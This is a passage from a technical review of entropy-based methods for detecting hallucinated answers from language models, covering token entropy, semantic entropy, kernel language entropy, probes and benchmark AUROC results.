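First-token confidence beat agreement in meaning by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone, which suggests that the ten extra answers mostly repeat information already in the first distribution. Gabriel and Wang also checked whether the score merely reflected answer length, because wrong answers tend to be longer. Once they accounted for correctness, the correlation with length almost vanished on PopQA, but a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models on TriviaQA.

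This is a good result for a score that takes so little compute, but it depends on the answer beginning with the fact. If a model splits its probability between "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams", the first token is "John" either way, so its entropy is close to zero. If the model answers in a full sentence, the first token's entropy may only reflect uncertainty about how to start the sentence. Gabriel and Wang don't claim that the method works on long texts.

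### Mean, maximum or sum?

Suppose an answer has five tokens with entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 1.28, 0.03 and 0.02. The third token is the one that fixes the fact. Now suppose the model adds twenty routine tokens, each with an entropy of 0.02, and compare both answers with a harmless text of 100 routine tokens:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, one uncertain | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
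| The same, plus twenty routine tokens | 0.07 | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| 100 routine tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

The mean falls by three quarters when the model adds padding, although the doubtful fact is still there. If developers rewarded a low mean, a model could improve its score just by being wordier. The sum has the opposite problem, since the harmless text scores as the most uncertain of the three.

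The padding does not change the maximum, and the maximum identifies the token to check. But it depends on a single position, so one place where several wordings would fit can set the score for a whole paragraph. It also tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high-entropy token. For a document with many claims, scoring each claim separately makes more sense than giving the whole text one score.

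### The entropy of a whole sequence

The sum does have one theoretical advantage, which is its link to the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. By the chain rule for entropy,

$$H(Y) = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<l}}\left[H(Y_l \mid y_{<l})\right]$$

where $Y$ is the whole answer, $Y_l$ is its token at position $l$, and $y_{<l}$ is everything before that token. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the beginnings the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Adding up the token entropies of one answer follows only one of those beginnings.

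Suppose we ask a model where someone was born. Its first token is "Paris" or "New", each with probability 0.5. It stops after "Paris". After "New", it writes "York" with probability 0.9 or "Orleans" with probability 0.1, then stops.

| Answer | Probability | Surprisal | Sum of token entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| New York | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| New Orleans | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
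| Weighted average | | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Both columns average to 0.86 nats, the entropy of the whole answer, though no single answer gives that figure. The entropy of the first token, 0.69 nats, is the first term in the chain rule. The other terms can't be negative, so it is a lower bound on the entropy of the whole answer. This helps explain why first-token confidence can do well on short answers, where the later terms are often small.

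With three possible answers the average is easy to compute. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and the model would have to compute the probability of each. Malinin and Gales therefore estimate the entropy from $N$ sampled outputs. One of their two estimates averages the surprisal of the outputs and the other averages their token entropies:

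$$\hat{H}_{\text{surprisal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{-\log P(y^{(i)})}{L_i}$$

$$\hat{H}_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar{H}_i$$

Here $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th output, $L_i$ is its length in tokens and $\bar{H}_i$ is its mean token entropy. The chain-rule version may need fewer samples, because it uses the full distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the token drawn. In the birthplace example, one draw of "New Orleans" gives a surprisal of 3.00, but the token entropies add up to at most 1.02. The surprisal version is noisier but, as Malinin and Gales note, more sensitive to which outputs were drawn. Unlike the chain-rule version, it distinguishes "New York" from "New Orleans".

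Both estimates divide by length, which changes the quantity they estimate. In the example, they converge to 0.60 nats per token as the number of samples grows, rather than to 0.86, because each two-token answer counts for half as much.

Malinin and Gales also found that plain random sampling needed too many outputs to be practical for translation and speech recognition. They instead used beam search, which keeps a short list of high-probability outputs as the output is generated. Each output appears only once on that list, so they weighted it by its probability. The estimate takes little extra compute when the system already runs beam search, but it leaves out the many unlikely outputs that can make up a large share of the entropy.

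Some papers use "length-normalised entropy" to mean the average token entropy of a single output, while others use it for an estimate from many samples. In the example, the single-output figure is 0.69 if the model writes "Paris" and 0.51 if it writes "New York". The many-sample figure is 0.60 in both cases, because it describes the question and not the particular answer. Comparing two papers' results therefore requires checking how many outputs each score used and whether it averaged entropy or surprisal.

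### A detector that needs only a few log-probabilities

Moslonka and colleagues built a detector for cases where a user has one answer and about 15 log-probabilities per token. It starts from the entropy production rate, which is the mean token entropy computed from those log-probabilities. They measure it in bits (about 0.69 nats each), but the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking.

A weighted version of the entropy score treats each rank separately. At every position, the most likely token contributes $-p_1 \log_2 p_1$ to the entropy, the second most likely contributes $-p_2 \log_2 p_2$, and so on. For each rank, the detector takes the mean and maximum of this contribution over the answer, which gives 30 numbers per answer. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, learns a weight for each number from answers labelled right or wrong and outputs a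 score between 0 and 1.

Separate weights let the detector use the shape of the distribution. Plain entropy can be the same for an even split between two tokens and for one clear favourite with many unlikely alternatives. For example, two tokens with probability 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a distribution with one token at 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over 40 others. Including the maxima means that one very uncertain token still affects the result for a long answer.

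The team trained the detector on TriviaQA, using four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Another language model labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference answers, and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. The team then applied the detector, without retraining, to a second set of trivia questions and to 50 questions about a company's annual report. For the report questions, the task was to detect whether the model had the relevant page when it answered.

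| Test | AUROC of plain rate | AUROC of weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 |
| WebQuestions | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Missing page in annual report | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 |

The weighted version beat the plain rate for every model on every test, though on WebQuestions the gain was sometimes under 0.02 and neither score was strong. The results on the annual report are encouraging but come from a single 81-page document. They measure whether the model had the information it needed, not whether its answer was true.

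When the team varied the number of log-probabilities for one of the models, performance levelled off at about 8 to 10 per token, so the limit of 20 in many interfaces should have little effect. Computing a score took about 80 microseconds, compared with at least 10 seconds for a method that samples ten more answers. The detector can also score individual tokens as the model writes them, so a program can highlight doubtful words. Annotators found these highlights acceptable in 78% of cases.

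Moslonka and colleagues designed the method for closed models but tested it on open ones, using only the log-probabilities a closed interface would return. They did not test it on models with over 100 billion parameters, long answers or extended reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 no longer return log-probabilities, so the method is now probably most practical with open-weight models. Users of those models can get the full distribution but may want a detector that is fast and simple to run.

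## How can entropy be measured over meanings instead of words?

Every score built from logits treats different wordings as different outputs. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". But the first two answers state the same fact, so the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33 nats.

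Wording adds more entropy to some questions than to others, because some facts have many natural phrasings and others have only one, and full sentences vary more than single words. This changes how questions rank by entropy, so a filter based on word-level entropy would reject some answers just because there are many ways to say them.

### The algorithm

To compute semantic entropy, a program first samples several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, at temperature 1. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and mark right or wrong.

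The program then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Leeds" entails "She was born in England", but not the other way round, so these go in different groups. The program attaches the question to both answers before testing them, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement. It can test entailment with a small model trained for the task, such as DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, or with a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5.

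```
function semantic_entropy(model, question):
    answers = 10 samples from model at temperature 1
    groups  = []
    for each a in answers:
        for each g in groups, until a has a group:
            if a entails g[0] and g[0] entails a, given question:
                add a to g
        if a has no group: start a new group with a
    p = share of the answers, or of the probability, in each group
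    return -sum(p * log(p))
```

The program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group, using two entailment tests per comparison. Ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

The simpler version of the last step counts the answers in each group and uses the group's share of the total as its probability, p. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy terms (−p ln p) are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which add up to 0.90 nats. Some implementations, such as the one in *HalluScan* (2026), divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to get a score between 0 and 1.

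| Group sizes | Semantic entropy (nats) | Divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 1 |

If all ten answers had different wordings, counting strings instead of meanings would give 2.30 in every row.

The other version uses the probabilities of the answers. For each sample, the program takes the average log-probability per token and exponentiates it, so that long answers don't get tiny probabilities. It adds up these values within each group and divides by the total for all groups, which is necessary because the values can add up to more than one. Suppose three samples are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon", with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The Paris group has 1.1 out of 1.4, or 0.79, and the entropy is 0.52 nats. Counting samples instead gives shares of two thirds and one third, and an entropy of 0.64 nats.

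The formula for the last step changed between the two Oxford papers. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues averaged the surprisals of the groups with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, because the rare meaning counts as much as the common one. Weighting each group by its probability gives 0.33 nats. OATML reports that this weighting gave much better results, and that bugs in the handling of tokens had also made the 2023 results worse.

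Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well as using probabilities. Counting needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed models that don't return log-probabilities.

### Results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the largest model's ten answers formed 1.9 groups on average when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the groups reached 0.79.

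The 2024 *Nature* paper brought the method to a much wider audience. It covered six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school maths, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the reference answers. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset:

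| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

For P(True), the model is shown its own sampled answers and gives the probability that its main answer is true. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, whereas P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so its disadvantage relative to semantic entropy may be smaller for today's models. The team withheld the passages supplied with some datasets because the models made too few mistakes when they could read them. The results are therefore for models answering from memory.

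Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, the errors they designed it for, because the labels include wrong answers of every kind. They also argue that confabulations must make up a large share of all errors, because the trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds too and still did worse than their method. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may just have been weak.

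When all the samples agree in meaning, the entropy is zero even if they are wrong. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of these answers are wrong in some datasets. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token-level uncertainty from the same samples, but reports that consistently confident errors are still hard to identify.

### Scoring the claims in a paragraph

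A paragraph contains many facts, and two samples of it may differ because one covers a person's family and the other covers their career. Resampling each sentence doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may be about something else. Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer, without giving the answer away.
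3. The original model answers each question three times, given the question and the text that came before the claim.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the six entropies to get a score for the claim.

Suppose a biography says someone was born in Leeds. One question might be "Where was she born?" If the three new answers are Leeds, York and Hull, then together with the original Leeds they form groups of 2, 1 and 1, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. If all three new answers are Leeds, the entropy is zero.

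Step 4 includes the original claim, but the score still doesn't show which answer differs from the others. If all three new answers are York, the groups have 3 and 1 answers and the entropy is 0.56 nats. The entropy is the same if two new answers agree with the claim and one doesn't, although the claim looks much safer in that case.

The team tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better on one measure, the accuracy of the claims left after removing the most doubtful 20%. With only 21 biographies from one model, small differences between the methods don't mean much.

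GPT-4 often declined to answer the questions, and several refusals could be mistaken for agreement. The team therefore set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". They attribute most of the procedure's errors to badly targeted questions. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because each claim needs 18 new answers, or 2,700 for the whole test, plus the calls for writing questions and comparing answers.

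### Using degrees of similarity

The grouping step allows only two outcomes, same or different, so "Granny Smith" counts as being as far from "apple" as from "house". This is a bigger problem for longer answers, which rarely match in every detail. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups for one 8-billion-parameter model. If every sample ends up in its own group, the counting version gives 2.30 nats for every question and can't rank the questions.

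Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with a table of similarities between answers. They run an entailment model on every pair in both directions and give each result a weight of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The two weights for each pair add up to the strength of the link between those answers. A function called a heat kernel then turns the network of links into a similarity matrix $K$, which also takes account of indirect links through other answers. They scale this matrix so that its diagonal entries add up to one, and compute its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

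$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. This is Shannon's formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

For two answers with similarity $s$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+s}{2},\ \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If the answers have nothing in common, $s$ is 0 and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same as for two separate groups. If they mean the same thing, $s$ is 1 and the entropy is 0. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.33 nats.

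Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of the answers, some choice of $K$ reproduces semantic entropy. Suppose a group has $m$ answers and a total probability of $p$. If the entries of $K$ are $p/m$ for answers within that group and zero for answers in different groups, then the group contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to $p$.

The method beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and dataset tested. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model, it raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.14 on each of five datasets. For a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, the change ranged from −0.02 to 0.11. The method works from text alone and needs no more samples than semantic entropy, but it requires comparing every pair of answers and choosing the kernel's settings. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies a similar idea to the alternative tokens at a single position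 to score individual claims.

### Predicting semantic entropy in a single pass

OATML estimates that calculating semantic entropy takes about ten times as much compute as answering the question once. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this extra computation by predicting the entropy from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text.

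To train the probe, a linear classifier, the researchers sample ten answers to each question in a set and compute the semantic entropy of those answers. They label each question as high or low entropy, placing the threshold where it best separates the scores into two clusters. They then train the probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so any suitable set of questions will do. Using the probe takes almost no computation beyond generating one answer.

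The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked nearly as well on the last token of the question, so a system could decide not to answer before generating any text. Some of the highest scores came from a biology dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers and therefore low entropy, so a probe could do well just by detecting the type of question.

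To check whether a probe tracked uncertainty, the team gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though its training data had no questions with passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with ones trained directly on whether answers were correct. Both detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 percentage points higher in AUROC on average, depending on the model and answer length. One possible reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. They also require access to hidden states, which closed models don't provide.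 Because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, they can't be expected to detect the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Too few samples

Each sample costs money, so the number is usually small. OATML says about five are enough, and *Anchor and Check* (2026) found ten did no better than five on the same three models. But ten samples can easily miss a meaning. If a model gives an alternative answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

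In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the counting version with ten samples underestimated entropy on average, judged against an estimate from 100 samples. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of their corrections uses the Good–Turing estimate, which here is the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once. With groups of 6, 3 and 1, this share is 10%. The correction reduces each group's probability by 10%, then divides each entropy term by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample. This raises the estimate from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. For groups of 9 and 1, it rises from 0.33 to 0.53 nats.

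McCabe and colleagues use a modified version that also works when all ten answers differ, where the standard estimate of the number of groups divides by zero. For all five models tested (3.8 to 12 billion parameters) and on all four datasets, it was closer to the 100-sample figure than the plain count was. *SENECA* (2026) offers another estimator for small samples. Neither Good–Turing nor the modified version helps much when all ten answers agree, because the sample then contains no evidence of a missing meaning.

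A more accurate estimate of entropy isn't necessarily much better at finding errors. In the same study, two estimates of the number of possible meanings detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, and about as well as kernel language entropy. Knowing the number of possible meanings may be enough to rank answers.

### Errors in the grouping

Mistakes by the entailment model can change the score as much as real uncertainty does. Suppose nine of ten answers agree, but the entailment model puts three of the nine in a separate group because they are much longer. The group sizes change from 9 and 1 to 6, 3 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.90 nats. Wrongly merging groups lowers the entropy and can hide a real disagreement.

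Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's judgements by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Those answers were short, and the harder cases often depend on the question. OATML describes a model that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent when the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames. In another case, the grouping separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where one answer is just less specific than the other.

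Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the comparison step now limits these methods more than the entropy formula does. When they gave entailment models pairs of correct answers, one terse and one wordy, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, the average similarity was only 0.29. Embeddings, which represent each text as a vector, had the opposite problem. Changing only the key fact in a correct answer still left the two versions with an average similarity of 0.91.

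They then trained their own comparer on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It learned to place correct answers to the same question close together and far from wrong ones. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it. Training it requires questions with known answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need.

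Grouping answers by entailment doesn't always help. For very short answers, *Anchor and Check* found that using a small entailment model instead of exact matching lowered the AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points on two trivia datasets. In a sample of 200 pairs that the model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Short answers vary less in wording, so grouping them by meaning helps less and the mistakes matter more.

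Papers use the name "semantic entropy" for different procedures. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75, and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also replaces entailment with embeddings. Their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Farquhar and colleagues.

### Ambiguous questions and questions with several answers

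Even perfect grouping can't correct for ambiguous questions or questions with several correct answers, like the earlier one about French cities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests both kinds with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out so much context that the right response is to ask what the user means.

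The study ran five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored how well each uncertainty measure identifies the answers to reject. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 is as good as knowing which answers are wrong. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with a single answer, 0.429 on questions with several, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions. The scores for mean token entropy fell by similar amounts.

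Having several valid answers misleadingly raises the entropy, while ambiguity can misleadingly lower it. If someone asks when "the war" ended and the model always interprets this as the Second World War, it will answer 1945 every time and the entropy will be zero, even though the user may have meant a different war. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, but its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

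## How well does entropy separate right answers from wrong ones?

Most of the results so far come from a few models or a few sets of questions. In May 2026, Villani and colleagues published a broader test of token entropy on ten models and eight question sets. Six of the models have open weights and 1 to 13 billion parameters. The other four are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini. The questions cover trivia, Google searches, biomedicine, passages of text and school maths.

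Each model answered 500 questions from each set, except one maths set with only 300. Every prompt included five example questions with answers. The models' answers were short, with a median length of 4 to 15 tokens depending on the question set. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer, and every answer it marked incorrect counted as a hallucination. GPT-4.1-nano judged the open models and GPT-5.4 judged the OpenAI ones, so any comparison between the two groups also reflects a change of judge. The share of wrong answers ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%.

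### The Calibrated Entropy Score

To offset the weaknesses of the mean and the maximum, Villani and colleagues combine the two. They first collect the token entropies from a set of right answers and define $F(z)$ as the share of those tokens with an entropy of $z$ or less. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of a new answer is

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \cdot F(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

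The earlier answer with five tokens had a mean entropy of 0.28 and a maximum of 1.28. If 80% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy of 0.28 or less, and 96% have 1.28 or less, the answer's score is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.96}$, or 0.88. Converting both numbers to shares puts them on the same scale, so the maximum doesn't outweigh the mean. "Calibrated" refers only to this conversion, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean the answer has an 88% chance of being wrong.

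Estimating $F$ in this way requires labelled answers, but a second version uses the tokens of all answers, right and wrong, and works just as well. Replacing half of the tokens behind $F$ with tokens from wrong answers moved the median AUROC from 0.6531 to 0.6533. This makes sense because $F$ always increases with entropy, so it can't change how answers rank by their mean or maximum, only the balance between the two.

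The method comes with mathematical guarantees, which assume that the token entropies in right answers are independent draws from a single distribution. One of them says how much data $F$ needs: with 185 right answers, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value everywhere with 95% probability. Another says that the false alarm rate falls exponentially with the number of tokens, $m$:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

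where $\mu_0$ is the average token entropy in right answers, $\mu$ is a threshold above it, and $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. For 15 tokens, a threshold 0.1 nats above the average and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 0.998, so it rules out almost nothing. At 1,000 tokens it is still 0.87.

The bound is loose, and errors fell much faster in a simulation. Villani and colleagues built artificial right and wrong sequences by drawing tokens at random from pooled right and wrong answers, respectively. Error rates were around 30 to 40% at about ten tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000. But the simulation is a poor guide to long documents, because every token in its wrong sequences comes from a wrong answer, while a real biography with one false date may contain only two or three suspicious tokens, however long it is.

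### A small difference between the tokens

Before testing the score, the team pooled the token entropies from right answers and from wrong answers for each of the 80 combinations of model and question set. They compared the two pools using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 cases.

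The difference was also small. The median Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread, was 0.19. If token entropies were normally distributed, a random token from a wrong answer would have higher entropy than one from a right answer only 55% of the time. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions had a median of 10 percentage points. A gap of that size becomes statistically significant only with about 370 tokens from each group, far more than one short answer contains.

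The test also treats every token as independent evidence, although tokens in the same answer share a question. Villani and colleagues checked whether neighbouring tokens have similar entropies and found a weak median correlation of 0.06. That check only compares tokens within an answer, so it can't detect whether all of them have high entropy because the question is hard. Some of the 72 results may therefore be less certain than they appear.

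The team argues that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond its mean. When they subtracted each group's mean, the remaining difference was significant in all 80 cases. Oddly, removing a difference made more results significant, probably because many tokens have an entropy close to zero. Suppose 60% of the tokens in both groups have an entropy of exactly zero, and the group means are 0.2 and 0.3 nats. Subtracting the means moves the zeros to −0.2 in one group and −0.3 in the other, which creates a gap of at least 60 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. The test correctly finds that one distribution isn't a shifted copy of the other, but we wouldn't expect a simple shift in a quantity that can't go below zero. AUROC is needed to determine whether the shape helps to find errors.

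### How well the scores rank answers

These are the AUROCs for two of the ten models, using the version of CES that needs no labels:

| Question set | Llama-3-8B, mean entropy | Llama-3-8B, CES | GPT-4o-mini, mean entropy | GPT-4o-mini, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.659 | 0.661 |
| DROP (counting and sums from a passage) | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
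| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.682 | 0.669 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

All of these are better than chance, but none is close to a reliable test of truth. A model can do well on one set and badly on another, and the sets rank differently for different models. TriviaQA, for example, is one of the easiest sets for Llama-3-8B and one of the hardest for GPT-4o-mini.

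CES barely improves on mean entropy. Across all 80 combinations, the median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for mean entropy. A paired comparison found a statistically significant advantage for CES, but the typical gain was only 0.007. Even that may be a slight overestimate. The team compared 44 variants of the formula on the same 80 combinations and found that theirs ranked best, so part of its advantage could come from selecting the best variant on the test data.

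They also computed AUROC on the same answers that they used to estimate $F$. This matters less for the version without labels, since $F$ then contains no information about which answers are right. A bigger source of error is that some combinations of model and dataset have few wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 on SVAMP, the AUROC of CES was 0.545 with a standard error of 0.084, which is compatible with both no skill (0.5) and a respectable 0.70.

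The reported AUROCs for perplexity match those for mean entropy to three decimal places in all 80 cases. The two are different quantities, so an exact match every time is very unlikely. The code may have calculated perplexity from the entropies, in which case the study doesn't compare the two.

The study also compared CES with methods that sample ten more answers. Kernel language entropy had a slightly better average rank among the 17 methods (6.16 against 6.29), but the difference wasn't significant. Semantic entropy did worse than CES in 72% of the combinations. Its scores for GPT-4o-mini, including the version that counts answers, ranged from 0.53 to 0.67, well below the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that their models answered from memory, which left more room for uncertainty, and in full sentences, which allowed more ways to word each answer.

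P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, looks like a stronger rival to entropy. It had a higher AUROC than CES in only 4 of 48 combinations for the open models, but in 21 of 32 for the OpenAI models. On biomedical questions with GPT-4o-mini, P(True) reached 0.85 and CES 0.70. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because P(True) beat CES on only three of the eight sets for GPT-4.1, the largest of the four OpenAI models. Still, entropy's advantage over asking the model seems specific to the small open models on which researchers usually test it.

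### What an AUROC of 0.70 means in practice

AUROC describes pairs of answers, but a filter accepts or rejects each answer separately. To estimate how well a filter could work, suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. With an AUROC of 0.70, the means of the two distributions are 0.74 standard deviations apart.

Suppose 270 of 1,000 answers are wrong, matching the median of 27%, and we set the threshold to flag 20% of the right answers, or 146. The threshold is then 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the right answers and 0.10 above the centre of the wrong ones, so it flags 46% of the wrong answers, or 124. Of the 270 flagged answers, about 46% are therefore wrong. Removing them leaves 730 answers, of which 146 are wrong. The filter reduces the error rate from 27% to 20% but removes over a quarter of the answers.

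The same calculation for other AUROCs gives:

| AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Flags that are correct | Error rate among answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 28% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.65 | 38% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 46% | 46% | 20% |
| 0.79 | 62% | 53% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 61% | 7% |

The 0.65 row is close to the median result for mean entropy and CES. A filter like that is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but most of the answers it flags are correct, and it misses most of the errors.

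The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only 4% of answers are wrong, a filter with an AUROC of 0.70 and the same threshold still catches 46% of the errors, but only about 9% of its flags are correct. A more accurate model can therefore make the filter more annoying to use, even if entropy separates its right and wrong answers just as well. Real entropy scores are skewed, so actual percentages will differ from those in the table.

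### Other tasks and longer texts

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets that include summaries, code, scientific problems and calls to software tools as well as short questions. The four main models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the outputs, and the benchmark left out cases where a model declined to answer.

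The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models. Length-normalised entropy is computed here from five sampled answers. The probe, SAPLMA, takes hidden states as input and is trained on labelled outputs from the same dataset.

| Task | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
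| Summaries | 0.54–0.64 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.57–0.67 |
| School maths | 0.63–0.78 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Science problems | 0.51–0.65 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Code | 0.54–0.68 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Tool calls | 0.66–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Multilingual reading questions | 0.60–0.79 | 0.56–0.79 | 0.64–0.75 |

Entropy is almost useless for summaries, where many different outputs are acceptable. It does better on tool calls, which have a fixed format and usually one right answer. The probe's advantage suggests that the models' internal states contain information about errors that their output probabilities don't show, but the probe needs labeled training examples. Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a better detector, since several other methods that read them did worse than perplexity.

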